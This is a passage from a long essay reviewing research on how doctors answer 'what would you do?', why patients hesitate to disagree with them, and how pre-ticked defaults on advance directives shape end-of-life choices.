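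The ethicist Sokol (2007) points out in *What would you do, doctor?* that a doctor needs to know much more about a patient to say what is right for him than to say what she would do herself. Some patients who ask this question don't want a recommendation. Tucker Edmonds, Torke and colleagues (2015) suggest in *Doctor, What Would You Do?* that a patient may be looking for reassurance, permission, or help in thinking the decision through. The patient may also want to know whether the doctor would offer her own sister the same options.

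### What doctors choose for themselves

In *Physicians recommend different treatments for patients than they would choose for themselves*, Ubel, Angott and Zikmund-Fisher (2011) gave American primary care doctors one of two invented cases. They randomly assigned each doctor to imagine being the patient or to recommend a treatment to a patient.

In one case, 242 doctors chose between two operations for colon cancer. Both cure 80 patients in 100 without complications. With the first operation, 16 of the other 20 die within two years, and 4 survive with a colostomy, chronic diarrhoea, a bowel that is sometimes blocked, or a wound infection. With the second, all 20 die. The second operation therefore avoids four complications per hundred patients but leads to four more deaths. Yet 37.8 percent of the doctors chose it for themselves, and 24.5 percent recommended it to a patient.

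The other 698 doctors considered a new strain of bird flu that kills 10 percent of the people who catch it and puts 30 percent in hospital. A treatment halves both figures but kills 1 percent of patients itself, so overall deaths fall from 10 to 6 percent. It also permanently paralyses 4 percent of patients. For themselves, 62.9 percent of the doctors would refuse the treatment, while 48.5 percent recommended that a patient go without it.

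Ubel and colleagues suggested two biases, described in McCredie's *Answering the tricky question* (2011), that might affect people less when they decide for someone else. Omission bias means treating harm caused by an action as worse than the same harm caused by doing nothing. Betrayal aversion means minding a harm more when it comes from something that was supposed to protect you. Either bias could make a doctor reluctant to choose the flu treatment. Omission bias explains the colon cancer choices less well, since both options are operations.

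People don't seem to need medical training to choose differently for others than for themselves. Zikmund-Fisher, Sarr and colleagues (2006) asked 2,399 people to imagine a deadly flu and a vaccine that could also kill. According to Scientific American, people playing a doctor, a parent or a medical director were more likely to choose the vaccine than those deciding for themselves.

Doctors may therefore advise better than they choose. In Medical Xpress' *Doctors recommend different treatments for patients than for themselves* (2011), Ubel said that people thought living with a colostomy or paralysis was better than dying, but that emotions can push them away from the "right" decision. McCredie reports that more than 90 percent of respondents had preferred the colon cancer complications to death. If the doctors felt the same way, many of those who chose the deadlier operation went against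 their own values.

Ubel and colleagues were more careful in the study itself, calling the best choice in both cases "debatable", according to The Hospitalist's *Physicians Would Choose Different Treatments for Themselves, Patients*. In the colon cancer case, the best choice depends on how much the patient wants to avoid the complications compared with reducing his chance of death. Someone who dreads being paralysed by his own treatment may also be expressing a real preference rather than making a mistake. Advice has biases too. Ubel told Moyer (2011), in *Physicians don't always choose same treatment they'd recommend for patients*, that a surgeon might lean towards surgery even when there are better options.

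The gap between doctors' advice and their own choices can be much smaller. In *Do Surgeons Treat Their Patients Like They Would Treat Themselves?* (2015), 254 surgeons considered 21 invented hand and arm problems for which surgery was optional. On average, they recommended surgery in 44.2 percent of cases and chose it for themselves in 38.5 percent. Sometimes doctors are more willing to accept a treatment than to recommend it. *Therapy Preferences in Melanoma Treatment* describes an intensive cancer drug with a 1 percent chance of benefit, which 7 percent of doctors would accept themselves but only 3 percent would recommend. So a patient can't assume that doctors want less treatment for themselves than they recommend.

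Doctors also disagree about which treatments they would accept themselves. *Oncologists vary in their willingness to undertake anti-cancer therapies* cites surveys that found considerable differences over treatments for lung and urological cancers. The answer a patient gets may therefore depend on which doctor they ask.

### Whether the question gets a personal answer

*Providing patients with information about treatment choices* (Crawford and Dunlea, 2010) discusses a German experiment that tested how 515 psychiatrists respond to the question. The researchers recruited the psychiatrists at a conference and gave each of them one of two short cases. In the first, a patient had felt sad and tired for three weeks, and the choice was between an antidepressant and watchful waiting. In the second, a patient with schizophrenia who sometimes forgot his tablets was having a relapse, and the choice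 was between tablets and a depot, a long-acting injection.

The researchers randomly divided the psychiatrists into three groups. The first recommended a treatment as usual, the second imagined being ill and chose for themselves, and the third answered a patient who asked, "What would you do if you were me, doctor?" The table shows how many in each group chose the more intensive treatment.

| Psychiatrist's task | Antidepressant | Long-acting injection |
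|---|---|---|
| Make an ordinary recommendation | 79.3% | 46.4% |
| Answer the patient's question | 81.4% | 58.8% |
| Choose for themselves | 39.1% | 14.1% |

Psychiatrists' answers to the question were no closer to what psychiatrists would choose for themselves than their ordinary recommendations were. The answers were slightly further away, though that difference could be due to chance. A patient who asked would usually have heard that the psychiatrist would take an antidepressant, although most psychiatrists would have preferred to wait.

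These psychiatrists may have been answering honestly. "If you were me" can reasonably mean "if you had my illness and my values", and a doctor who hears it that way has no reason to describe her own preferences. But the written cases contained almost nothing about the patient's values, so the psychiatrists can't have based their answers on those values. Most seem to have answered a personal question with their usual professional advice.

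The German researchers suggested that psychiatrists might worry about being held responsible if a patient was harmed after copying their personal choice. Psychiatrists might also trust themselves more than their patients to come back for help if waiting failed. Crawford and Dunlea add that doctors want to relieve suffering and that companies promote new treatments, while nobody campaigns for doing less. They think psychiatrists may have recommended the injection partly because a relapse can affect other people, but they find it hard to see how that would explain the antidepressant recommendations.

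For *On defensive decision making*, Garcia-Retamero and Galesic surveyed 80 general practitioners and 80 of their patients in Spain in early 2010, asking them to choose between a risky treatment and a conservative one. The doctors chose much more conservatively for their patients than for themselves, even when they correctly predicted that the patients would want the riskier treatment. When asked why, 93 percent mentioned fear of legal consequences. Garcia-Retamero and Galesic concluded that patients can't blindly follow a doctor's advice and could get around the problem by asking what the doctor would do in their situation.

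The German experiment is better evidence on whether asking the question would work, because the researchers had psychiatrists answer it. The Spanish doctors stated their own choices on a questionnaire, and no patient was going to act on their answers. A doctor who recommends the cautious option because she fears a lawsuit has much the same reason to name it when a patient asks what she would do. General practitioners might be franker than psychiatrists, or franker with a patient they have known for years, but neither study tested that.

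The 93 percent figure should also be treated with some caution, because doctors may not know how much the law affects their decisions. *Defensive healthcare practice*, a review of interviews and similar research, found that clinicians readily agreed that defensive medicine exists but named few treatment decisions it had changed. Their main example was caesarean sections, and even for those they often had medical reasons as well.

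The same kind of gap appears in France, where lawsuits are rare. In *Comparing GPs' risk attitudes for their own health and for their patients'*, Nebout, Cavillon and Ventelou (2018) asked 1,568 general practitioners how willing they were to take risks, from 0 to 10. The average was 5.13 for their own health and 3.31 for their patients' health. They rule out a legal explanation because such lawsuits are extremely rare in France. The law probably isn't the whole explanation, but ruling it out goes a little too far, since people can fear things that seldom happen.

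Nebout and colleagues also consider whether the doctors were being paternalistic, or knew that they take more risks with their own health than most people do and were correcting for it. A doctor can accept more risk partly because she knows she will get the right care if something goes wrong. Her choice may therefore be a poor guide for a patient who would struggle to get an appointment, even if they have the same values.

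So the question could do harm even if doctors answered it frankly. In the colon cancer case, frank answers would have steered more patients towards the operation with the higher death rate. The personal wording may also make advice more persuasive. McCredie says that as a patient she has tended to give extra weight to advice that begins "If it were me …". If psychiatrists give their usual recommendation in those words, patients may follow it more readily without having learned anything new.

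### How a doctor can answer

Some doctors decline to answer. McCredie describes an oncologist who tells patients that what is right for her might not be right for them. Tucker Edmonds and colleagues mention a study in which specialists in newborn care refused parents' requests for a recommendation even though they felt more than 75 percent certain about what should happen. Doctors may fear having too much influence, or being blamed if things go badly. Sokol, like Quill and Brody, considers an outright refusal a form of abandonment.

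Sokol recommends that the doctor first find out what the patient means, then explain the values behind her answer and how different values might change it. In his example of a hip operation, the doctor might say that she would choose a general anaesthetic, despite its slightly higher risk, because she wouldn't like to be awake. She could add that a patient who doesn't mind hearing the surgeon hammering might prefer a regional anaesthetic, which has lower risks and will probably get him home sooner.

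The urologist could do the same with the prostate treatments. With the invented numbers above, surveillance is best for a man who thinks the cancer spreading would be less than twice as bad as incontinence, surgery is best if he thinks it would be more than four and a half times as bad, and radiotherapy is best in between. Few patients could put a number on their fears, but she could say, "If you mainly want the cancer gone, I'd have the operation. If you'd hate to be incontinent and could live with regular tests, I'd wait." A patient can then disagree about which description fits him without questioning her medical knowledge.

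Tucker Edmonds and colleagues apply this approach to a much harder case. A woman whose waters have broken just after 23 weeks of pregnancy must decide whether she wants her baby resuscitated, and she asks what her doctor would do. They recommend that the doctor listen to her concerns, find out what she is asking for, and consider how the doctor's own experience may be influencing the advice. The doctor should then establish whose values the woman wants to apply. If she wants to know what the doctor would do, the doctor can explain the personal circumstances behind the answer, but if she wants to know what she should do, the doctor has to ask about her values first.

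Their sample answers show how much can depend on the doctor. One doctor has seen many babies survive with severe medical problems and worries most about that outcome. Another points out that most babies born so early die but that many survivors do well, and would give the baby a chance because treatment can be withdrawn later. Both could be describing the same medical facts. A doctor who finds it hard to ask about values can instead describe two kinds of parents, those who want survival above all and those who most want to spare the child suffering. She can say what she tends to recommend to each and ask the woman which kind she is more like.

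Parents of older children often ask, "What would you do if this were your child?" The Incidental Economist's *What would you do if it were your kid?* quotes a doctor who thinks parents may assume that the best choice is the one doctors would make for people they love. They may also want the doctor to see their child as more than another case. On KevinMD (2013), a teacher of young doctors at Boston Children's Hospital warns that the doctor's values may not match the parents' and adds that the child's values matter too. CAPC's *What would you do if it were your child?* describes guidance for doctors to learn what matters most to the parents before replying.

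A doctor may still decline to answer if she can't find out what the patient values, or if she doesn't want to reveal her own values, provided she says so. Tucker Edmonds and colleagues think declining openly is better than presenting a personal preference as though it were medical certainty.

In the Associated Press's *Doctors choose riskier care for themselves* (2011), Ubel advises patients to ask for the reasons behind the doctor's answer. Doctors can also ask themselves what they would do. Quill told Moyer that a doctor who would choose something different from what she is recommending should check her thinking for bias.

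It isn't clear how much a doctor would reduce her influence by explaining her values. In the knee experiment, telling participants that the choice was theirs didn't stop the recommendation from swaying them. Adding "but that's just me" after naming a treatment may be equally ineffective. Asking what the patient cares about before recommending a treatment would probably help more.

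## Why patients do not object

A doctor who explains the values behind her advice still depends on the patient to tell her if his differ. Many patients, even well-educated and well-off ones, find this hard. Frosch, May and colleagues (2012), in *Authoritarian physicians and patients' fear of being labeled 'difficult'*, held six focus groups with 48 people in the San Francisco Bay Area. According to MedCity News' *Patients should risk the label of difficult to get the best care* (2012), about half had a graduate degree and 40 percent had incomes above $100,000. The participants strongly wanted to share decisions with their doctors, but felt they had to defer in the consulting room.

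Softness (2012) reports some of patients' reasons for not objecting in *Patients fear "rocking the boat" in doctors' visits*. One patient wondered whether a doctor who didn't get his way would be annoyed, and whether this would "lower the quality of my treatment". Another had apologised to his doctor for saying he needed more time to think about surgery. Patients also knew they might have to come back. According to a line Health Populi quotes from the study, they felt "dependent on the good will of their physicians".

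Frosch told Softness that the groups couldn't show how common these worries were, though he found it hard to imagine that poorer patients didn't share them. People in a group discussion may also encourage each other to complain.

### Willing to talk, unwilling to disagree

In *Communicating With Physicians About Medical Decisions* (2012), Adams, Elwyn and colleagues used focus groups to develop a survey, which they gave to 1,340 members of an online panel, all over 40, who had seen a doctor in the past year. Participants imagined a preference-sensitive decision about treating heart disease and rated, on seven-point scales, how they would behave and what they thought of disagreeing with the doctor. The researchers counted an average of 5 or more as a yes.

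| Answer | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Would ask questions | 93.1% |
| Would discuss their preferences | 94.0% |
| Would say so if they disagreed with the recommendation | 14.0% |
| Felt able to disagree | 79.0% |
| Thought disagreeing was socially acceptable | 14.0% |
| Thought disagreeing would lead to a good outcome | 15.2% |

Patients kept quiet mainly because they expected disagreement to go badly. Most thought they could disagree, so a lack of skill or nerve was not the main obstacle. Of those who would not disagree, 47.2 percent feared they would seem difficult, 40.0 percent thought it would damage their relationship with the doctor, and 51.5 percent worried it might stop them getting the care they wanted. Age, race, education, income and heart disease did not predict who would keep quiet.

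The 14 percent figure probably underestimates how often patients disagree in practice. The survey counted anyone who chose the middle of the scale as unwilling to disagree, and no respondent was facing a real treatment they didn't want. In the primary care recordings, patients actively resisted in 10 to 22 percent of visits. That percentage is based on all visits, including those where the patient had no objection, but it also counts questions as resistance, and almost everyone in the survey was willing to ask questions.

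The gap between 94 and 14 percent suggests that timing matters. If a man tells his urologist that he would hate to be incontinent after she has recommended surgery, he is disagreeing with her, whereas earlier he would just have been giving her information. Patients may therefore say much more if the doctor asks before recommending anything. The doctor also has to use the answer, because later advice that ignores it can override it, as it did for many of the German psychiatric patients.

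### Do doctors treat difficult patients worse?

Two Dutch experiments suggest that the fear of worse care has some basis. Medical Xpress' *'Difficult' patients increase doctors' misdiagnosis risk regardless of case complexity* (2016) describes both. In the first, Schmidt, Mamede and colleagues gave six written cases to 63 doctors who had nearly finished training in family medicine. Each case had two versions with identical symptoms and test results, one with a neutral patient and one with a difficult patient who, for instance, was aggressive or questioned the doctor's competence. Each doctor read three cases with neutral patients and three with difficult ones.

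On a scale from 0 to 1, the doctors' diagnoses scored 0.54 for difficult patients and 0.64 for neutral ones. The doctors made 42 percent more mistakes with difficult patients in complex cases and 6 percent more in simple cases, though that difference could be due to chance. When they went through the evidence again more carefully, their diagnoses improved, but the gap between difficult and neutral patients remained.

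*Why patients' disruptive behaviours impair diagnostic reasoning* (Mamede, Van Gog and colleagues, 2016) reports a second experiment, which examined why doctors diagnose difficult patients less accurately. Seventy-four trainee hospital doctors diagnosed eight cases and then wrote down what they remembered. Accuracy was 0.41 for difficult patients and 0.51 for neutral ones, although the doctors spent about as long on each. They remembered more of the difficult patients' behaviour (25.5 percent of the details, against 17.9 percent for neutral patients) and less of the clinical evidence (29.8 against 32.5 percent). Mamede and colleagues think that coping with the behaviour used up attention needed for the diagnosis. That is plausible, but the loss of clinical detail was small compared with the fall in accuracy, so something else may have contributed.

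The patients in these cases were very different from someone who simply prefers another treatment. Some made constant demands or seemed utterly helpless, and the second experiment added a patient who threatened the doctor and one who alleged discrimination. The closest examples to ordinary disagreement were a patient who ignored the doctor's advice and the one who doubted his competence. The doctors were also making a diagnosis, whereas a man choosing between surgery and surveillance already has one. So the experiments give patients reason to fear antagonising the doctor, but they don't show that polite disagreement leads to worse care.

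But patients may not be able to tell how a doctor will react to disagreement. Trachtenberg, Dugan and Hall (2005), who surveyed Americans about trust and involvement in medical decisions, advise doctors not to assume that an assertive patient distrusts them, which suggests that some doctors do. If a patient's care got slightly worse because he disagreed, he would probably never find out, so a few good experiences of disagreeing might not reassure him.

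Silence can also deprive the doctor of medical facts. *Occurrence of sensitive topics during ward round* describes a senior hospital doctor who wanted to switch a patient from his usual diazepam to lorazepam. The patient objected that he had hallucinated when given lorazepam during alcohol withdrawal. Withdrawal can cause hallucinations by itself, so he may have been wrong to blame the drug, but his doctor needed to know. Disagreements like this were associated with lower satisfaction among the study's patients, whose ward rounds had all touched on sensitive topics. The disagreement may have made them unhappy, or unhappy patients may have been more willing to disagree.

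### When a refusal looks like an accusation

Patients may worry about the doctor's feelings as well as their own care. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2019), in *Insinuation anxiety*, studied people's fear that an adviser will take a refusal as a sign of distrust. Suppose a doctor recommends a clinical trial to a patient who would rather stay on his current drug. He could have many reasons, such as being happy with the drug or disliking risk. But if the doctor has told him that she earns a fee for each patient she refers, his refusal may seem to suggest that she is corrupt.

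Disclosing a conflict of interest could therefore make patients trust the advice less but also make it more awkward to refuse. Sah and colleagues tested this in three experiments with 1,382 people, who imagined being a patient and listened to a recorded doctor. In some versions, the doctor disclosed a personal interest in what he was recommending.

Disclosure lowered trust and raised insinuation anxiety in all three experiments. In the first, where the doctor disclosed a referral fee, average anxiety rose from 2.41 to 3.13 on a five-point scale, and trust fell from 4.02 to 3.68. Participants' willingness to follow the advice hardly changed, perhaps because the two effects cancelled out. In the other two experiments, disclosure made participants less willing to follow the advice, as supporters of disclosure would hope.

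In the second experiment, some participants heard the disclosure from the doctor, while others read it on a sheet that the receptionist handed them beforehand. The sheet reduced trust about as much as hearing it from the doctor did, but people who read it were less willing to follow the advice (2.89 out of 5, against 3.14). They also reported somewhat less insinuation anxiety, though that difference could be due to chance. Telling participants that the law required the doctor to disclose made no detectable difference.

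Sah and colleagues suspected that people who only imagine refusing underestimate how awkward it feels, so they ran their fourth experiment on a ferry between Connecticut and Long Island. A man in business casual clothes offered passengers $5 to fill in a short survey. Afterwards, the 253 passengers could take the $5 or enter a lottery that paid between nothing and $10, and $4.72 on average. The man earned 50 cents each time someone chose the lottery. The table shows how many passengers chose it.

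| What the man said | All passengers | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 8% | 6% | 12% |
| Recommended the lottery | 20% | 15% | 32% |
| Recommended it and mentioned some risk | 17% | 22% | 12% |
| Recommended it and disclosed his bonus | 42% | 47% | 29% |

Passengers trusted him less when he disclosed the bonus, yet twice as many took his advice. The whole increase came from women. Sah and colleagues hadn't predicted this difference, and only 21 men heard the disclosure, so the finding needs replication. Insinuation anxiety is only one possible cause. It rose slightly among passengers as a whole, possibly by chance. Women who heard about the bonus did feel more of it, but they also felt more pressure to help the man.

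The same researchers had studied the pressure people feel to help an adviser in an earlier paper, *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013). Members of the public in Pittsburgh chose between two prize draws while a stranger who had advised them looked on. The second draw was worse, and in a pretest 98 percent of people had preferred the first. When advisers would win something only if their partner chose the second draw, most recommended it. Their partners chose it 42 percent of the time when the advisers kept this interest secret and 76 percent of the time when they disclosed it. With larger prizes, the shares were 30 and 75 percent.

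These people had a full list of the prizes and rated the first draw as more attractive, so few of those who chose the second can have been persuaded it was better. They felt less pressure when they could choose in private or change their minds later.

A patient probably feels less need to raise his doctor's income than to avoid insulting her, so the medical scenarios are the better guide to disclosure in a clinic. They also suggest that insinuation anxiety explains little of patients' silence in ordinary consultations. When the doctor disclosed nothing, average anxiety was between 2.0 and 2.4, below the middle of the scale. Anxiety may be higher in a patient who has known his doctor for years and is sitting opposite her.

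### Information does not remove the fear

Joseph-Williams, Edwards and Elwyn (2014) argue in *Power imbalance prevents shared decision making* that informing patients is not enough to stop them deferring to doctors. They had reviewed 44 studies of what patients said helped or stopped them from taking part in decisions. Patients needed information, but even well-informed ones often found it hard to use what they knew in front of a doctor. In Aghion and Tirole's model, by contrast, the principal defers only because of knowing too little.

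Patients don't object partly because many don't recognise that knowing what they prefer is a kind of expertise, so they leave the choice to the person who knows the medicine. Others try to be a "good" patient, which they take to mean passive and compliant, because they fear annoying the doctor and getting less or worse care. Joseph-Williams and colleagues add that doctors feel this pressure too when they become patients, despite their medical knowledge.

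Two more recent interview studies fit this account, although both are small. *Relevant treatment outcomes for individuals aged 60 and older* (2025) is based on interviews with 16 people with massive tears in the shoulder tendons, who tended to accept the treatment their doctor recommended however much information they had received. In *Shared decision-making between patients and healthcare providers at rural health facilities* (2025), a patient in eastern Uganda described health workers who were rude and quarrelsome instead of listening, so "you fail to express your view freely to them".

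Some patients learn to keep quiet long before they meet a particular doctor. A 42-year-old woman in *Shared decision-making in Cervical Cancer Care at Tikur Anbessa Specialized Hospital* (2026), a study from Addis Ababa, said that people there grow up thinking "physicians know better for us than we do for ourselves". A cancer doctor in the same study recalled a patient who was offended at being given a choice between chemotherapy and radiotherapy. She thought a competent doctor would have told her which was best. Families often lead decisions for older people in East Asia, according to *Exploring barriers and facilitators to shared decision-making for older adults* (2026), so a patient who objects may have to contradict relatives as well as a doctor.

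### Patients who want the doctor to decide

The woman in Addis Ababa was not afraid to speak, but she objected to having to choose. Many people elsewhere would sympathise. *Patient preferences for participating in clinical decisionmaking vary* summarises a national survey of nearly 3,000 Americans by Levinson, Kao and colleagues (2005). Fifty-two percent preferred to leave final decisions to their doctors. Black and Hispanic respondents were more likely to want this, and women were more likely than men to want an active role.

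But 96 percent also wanted their doctors to offer them choices and ask their opinions. The two groups must overlap, so at least 48 percent of respondents wanted the doctor both to ask their opinion and to make the final decision. These respondents would want a urologist, for example, to ask a patient what he fears most before deciding for him.

The share of patients who want to delegate depends heavily on how the question is worded. In Adams's survey, only 19.3 percent thought the doctor should be mostly responsible for the decision, while almost 70 percent wanted equal responsibility. Very few prostate cancer patients in the surveys pooled by Ihrig and colleagues wanted a passive role. Patients' wishes may also have changed, since a review by Chewning and colleagues (2012) found that their preference for taking part had grown over three decades.

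Delegating a decision can spare people distress. Botti, Orfali and Iyengar (2009) interviewed parents whose babies had died after the withdrawal of life support. Parents who had made that decision themselves felt worse afterwards than those whose doctors had made it. In related laboratory studies, people who imagined making such a choice also felt worse than those who imagined a doctor making it, yet they still resented the idea of giving it up. Choosing between two drugs for heart disease is unlikely to cause the same lasting distress, but smaller decisions can still be frightening. *Barriers and facilitators to shared decision-making in hospitals from policy to practice* (2021) found that some patients stay out of decisions because they fear making the wrong one, though the reviewers had low confidence in that finding.

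### Separating delegation from silence

Adams's survey can help separate the two explanations because it asked the same people whether they wanted the doctor to decide and whether they would disagree with her. Eighty-six percent would not voice disagreement. Even if that group included all of the 19.3 percent who wanted the doctor to be mostly responsible, two thirds of the whole sample wanted at least an equal part in the decision and still would not object to a recommendation they disliked.

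Only 14 percent of people overall said they would disagree with their doctor. Those who wanted to make their own medical decisions were twice as likely as the others to say so, but that was still only roughly a quarter of them. Wanting to delegate can't explain why the rest of this group would keep quiet. Some may have planned to go along with the doctor and then ignore the advice at home.

Another approach is to compare the role patients wanted with the role they think they had. In an American study by Janz and colleagues (2004), 46 percent of patients had the role they wanted, 17 percent would have liked more say, and 36 percent would have liked less. In a Swedish study by Ramfelt and colleagues (2000), 48 percent wanted more say and only 8 percent wanted less. So doctors sometimes push decisions onto patients who would rather not make them, and a doctor who assumes that every quiet patient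 is intimidated will misjudge some of them.

Patients' stated preferences are also imperfect evidence of what they want. A patient who believes disagreeing is pointless, or that his opinion is worth little, may tell a researcher he prefers the doctor to decide. Joseph-Williams and colleagues think clinicians often mistake patients who feel unable to take part for patients who don't want to. Researchers could make the same mistake when they survey patients.

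People in the Pittsburgh prize draws gave in less when nobody was watching, which suggests a better test. Researchers could give some men with prostate cancer the same advice, then ask some of them to tell the urologist their decision in person and others to send it later through someone else. Men who had knowingly left the choice to the urologist, or had come to agree with her, should mostly answer the same way in both groups. If more men chose surveillance when they answered privately, at least some of those who agreed to surgery in person had probably given in. Both groups would need the same time to think, or some of the difference could come from second thoughts.

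## Default options in advance directives and other medical choices

A form can influence what a patient chooses even when he fills it in at home, with no doctor present to offend. An advance directive is a set of written instructions for a person's future medical care, in case illness leaves them unable to decide. It usually names a surrogate to decide for the patient and includes a living will, which records the treatments the patient would want.

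A default option is what takes effect if the person does not choose something else. On an advance directive, it can be an X already printed beside one of the answers. The patient can cross it out, but he may also take it as advice, since whoever designed the form presumably had a reason for putting it there. Because nobody has given this advice aloud, he can't ask what the reason is or whether it considers his values.

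In *Recommendations implicit in policy defaults* (2006), McKenzie, Liersch and Finkelstein ran four experiments on organ donation and retirement saving. They found that people tend to see the default as the recommended course, and that this explains part of the default's influence on their choices.

### Why people keep the ticked answer

This implied endorsement is one of three explanations for default effects that *Partitioning Default Effects* (Dinner, Johnson and colleagues, 2011) distinguishes. Another is effort, because keeping the default saves people the work of crossing it out and figuring out what they want. The third is reference dependence, in which people judge the other options as gains or losses compared with the default. A patient may think first of the time he would lose by refusing life support if it is already ticked, but of the suffering it would add if comfort care is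 ticked instead.

Dinner and colleagues tested these explanations on 190 adults, who imagined that a contractor had fitted one kind of light bulb in their home and would swap it for another kind at no charge. Of the participants whose contractor had fitted inefficient bulbs, 43.8 percent kept them, while only 20.2 percent of those with efficient bulbs switched to the inefficient kind. Participants listed their thoughts before choosing, and they tended to list more points in favour of the bulb they already had, and to list them earlier. These differences statistically accounted for the default's effect.

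Participants who said they had followed the contractor's wishes or taken the easier option were no more likely than other participants to keep the default. This is only weak evidence against the other two explanations, because people often don't know what influenced them, as the knee experiment showed.

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 sets of results covering 73,675 people. In decisions with two options, making one the default raised the share of people who chose it by 27 percentage points on average. The effect varied a lot, and in two cases fewer people chose the option when it was the default. Defaults had a larger effect when they looked like a recommendation or the status quo. The effort of opting out made no detectable difference, but few of the researchers had made opting out hard, as governments sometimes do. Chile,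 for example, began to require a notarised statement from anyone who did not want to be an organ donor.

Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues (2015), in *Warning*, found that defaults affected choices even when they carried little implied recommendation and took no extra effort to change. They asked several hundred well-educated Americans to complete an imaginary directive with answers already ticked. They then told some participants that other people had received the opposite ticks, so the ticks were unlikely to be a recommendation. These participants filled in a second form with nothing ticked, where keeping an answer took as much work as changing it. Averaged over five treatments, such as a feeding tube, 47.3 percent chose comfort on the second form if comfort had been ticked on the first, compared with 36.3 percent if longer life had been ticked. The first form may have changed how they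 thought about the treatments, or they may have wanted to be consistent.

### Trials with real directives

Scott Halpern, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, has led two trials with directives that could govern patients' actual care. *Default Options in Advance Directives Influence How Patients Set Goals* (Halpern, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2013) reports the smaller one, which recruited 132 outpatients who had lung cancer or another incurable chest disease and no directive yet. The researchers randomly gave each patient one of three forms. One had relieving pain and suffering and refusing life-sustaining treatments already ticked. Another had living as long as possible and accepting those treatments ticked. The third had nothing ticked. A nurse explained that patients could choose any option, and those with ticked forms learned how to cross out an answer and initial another.

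*Effect of default options in advance directives on hospital-free days* (2020) reports the larger trial, in which Halpern and his colleagues recruited 515 seriously ill patients at 20 clinics linked to hospitals in Philadelphia and Pittsburgh. They used the same three kinds of form. The table shows how many patients in each trial chose comfort as their overall goal. The columns for all patients count anyone who didn't return a valid form as not choosing comfort.

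| Form | 2013, forms returned | 2013, all patients | 2020, forms returned | 2020, all patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort ticked | 77% | 50% | 63.5% | 33.9% |
| Blank | 61% | 47% | 49.5% | 28.5% |
| Longer life ticked | 43% | 31% | 37.5% | 22.0% |

The 77 percent is probably a little too high, because some patients who disliked the pre-ticked comfort option may not have returned the form. Judging by the percentages, only 26 of the 40 patients given the comfort form returned it, compared with 33 of the 43 given the blank one. But Halpern and colleagues point out that counting every missing form as a rejection of comfort understates the default's effect. The larger trial is more convincing because patients returned the three forms at similar rates, between 51 and 55 percent.

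In the smaller trial, a researcher telephoned the patients who had returned their forms, explained how the three versions differed, read their answers back and asked if they wanted to change anything. Only 2 of the 95 said they would reconsider. One changed only his surrogate and the other never sent in a new form, so nobody changed a choice about care. Halpern and colleagues conclude that patients were content for the form to guide them. That may be true, but the signed form had by then become a default too, because replacing it would have meant more paperwork and a valid directive needed two witnesses or a notary.

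Other researchers have found similar effects in hypothetical directives. For *The Influence of Default Options on the Expression of End-of-Life Treatment Preferences* (2007), Kressel, Chapman and Leventhal mailed a survey to patients aged 65 or over, and 106 replied. Some marked the situations in which they would want doctors to withhold treatment, so leaving a line blank meant accepting it. Others marked the situations in which they would want treatment, so a blank meant refusing it. The first group favoured treatment more than the second.

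Ye, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Structuring healthcare advance directives*, surveyed 179 patients with advanced cancer in the Chinese province of Shandong, who knew that their answers would not affect their care. Comfort was much less popular there than in the American trials, but ticking it in advance still doubled the share who chose it, from 16.3 to 32.6 percent. The groups were small, though. Support for longer life was 58.1 percent on one form with nothing ticked and 37.2 percent on another that differed only in listing longer life first. Chance may therefore explain much of the other differences too.

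The registry entry for *Study of Default Options in Advance Directives*, a trial with American veterans, lists 62 participants in Philadelphia and an end date in 2015, but no results.

### Why the forms did not change the care

In the larger trial, the three groups did not differ detectably in quality of life, where they died, how often they went into hospital or intensive care, or hospital costs. Halpern and his colleagues had designed the trial mainly to check that the ticked forms did not reduce the number of days patients spent alive and out of hospital. They found no reduction, with a median of 554 days with comfort ticked, 550 with longer life ticked and 486 with the blank form. But according to *Ethics of Default Options for Advance Directives* (2020), Halpern had also expected the comfort default to improve quality of life or lower costs.

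One reason for the lack of difference is that, among all patients, the share who chose comfort was only 12 percentage points higher with the comfort form than with the life-extending one. Even if each of those extra patients avoided ten days in hospital as a result, the average for the whole group would fall by only 1.2 days, which a trial with about 160 patients per group would be very unlikely to detect. So the trial doesn't show that doctors ignore directives.

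A directive also matters only if the patient becomes unable to decide, the doctors can find it, and it covers the situation. A doctor can't tell from a general preference for comfort whether to treat pneumonia that the patient would probably survive. Even with a directive, the family often makes the final decision. In the Shandong survey, about four in five patients gave their relatives the right to decide.

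Relatives may also trust a directive less if they know that somebody else ticked the answers. Cloughesy, Campagna and colleagues (2023) tested this with 1,706 people, who played patients and their spouses. Those playing patients completed a directive with or without the comfort option already ticked. Both partners then imagined that the patient would die without treatment but had a reason to live longer, such as the birth of a granddaughter, and decided whether to accept treatment. Pre-ticking comfort roughly doubled the odds of choosing it on the form. But when a patient had chosen comfort, the odds that someone later overrode that choice were 1.5 times as high if it had been pre-ticked, and people had less confidence in those answers. This could help explain why defaults changed the forms but not the care in Halpern's trials, although nobody in the experiment was ill.

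### What happens if nobody fills in a form

The default in hospitals is to try to restart a patient's heart if it stops, unless someone has recorded a decision against resuscitation. This is why doctors raise the question with patients and relatives beforehand. *Default options in advance directives* (2016), the plan for Halpern's larger trial, notes that most seriously ill Americans want to avoid burdensome treatment near the end of life but often receive it unless they or their families ask for something else.

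In Britain, people who put their wishes in writing typically complete an "advance decision to refuse treatment", so anyone who wants comfort has to refuse something. Hodges, Stoyanova and Galizzi (2023), in *End-of-Life Preferences*, compared this wording with American wording in an online experiment with 801 British residents. With the American wording, 84.1 percent chose comfort over longer life, compared with 65.4 percent when the same choice began "I would like to exercise my right to refuse treatment". Neither version had a preselected answer, so the wording alone made treatment look like the normal course. However, the participants' average age was 34, and the effect was less certain among the older half.

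### Do patients have a preference for the form to displace?

Halpern and colleagues think many seriously ill patients have no deep-seated preference about their care at the end of life. People rarely make this choice and seldom learn whether they chose well, so they may construct a preference when someone asks for one. If so, no form can be neutral, because the patient has no existing preference for it to record. But a patient may have a preference, or be able to reach one by thinking, and the X already printed on the form may stop him from working out what he wants.

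The larger trial allows a rough estimate of how many patients this disagreement concerns. Among patients who returned a form with longer life ticked, 37.5 percent chose comfort instead, and among those who returned a form with comfort ticked, 36.5 percent did not choose it. If the groups were otherwise alike and nobody rejected an answer just because it was ticked, these patients would have chosen the same way on either form, and the remaining 26 percent went along with whichever answer was ticked. The same calculation gives 34 percent for the smaller trial.

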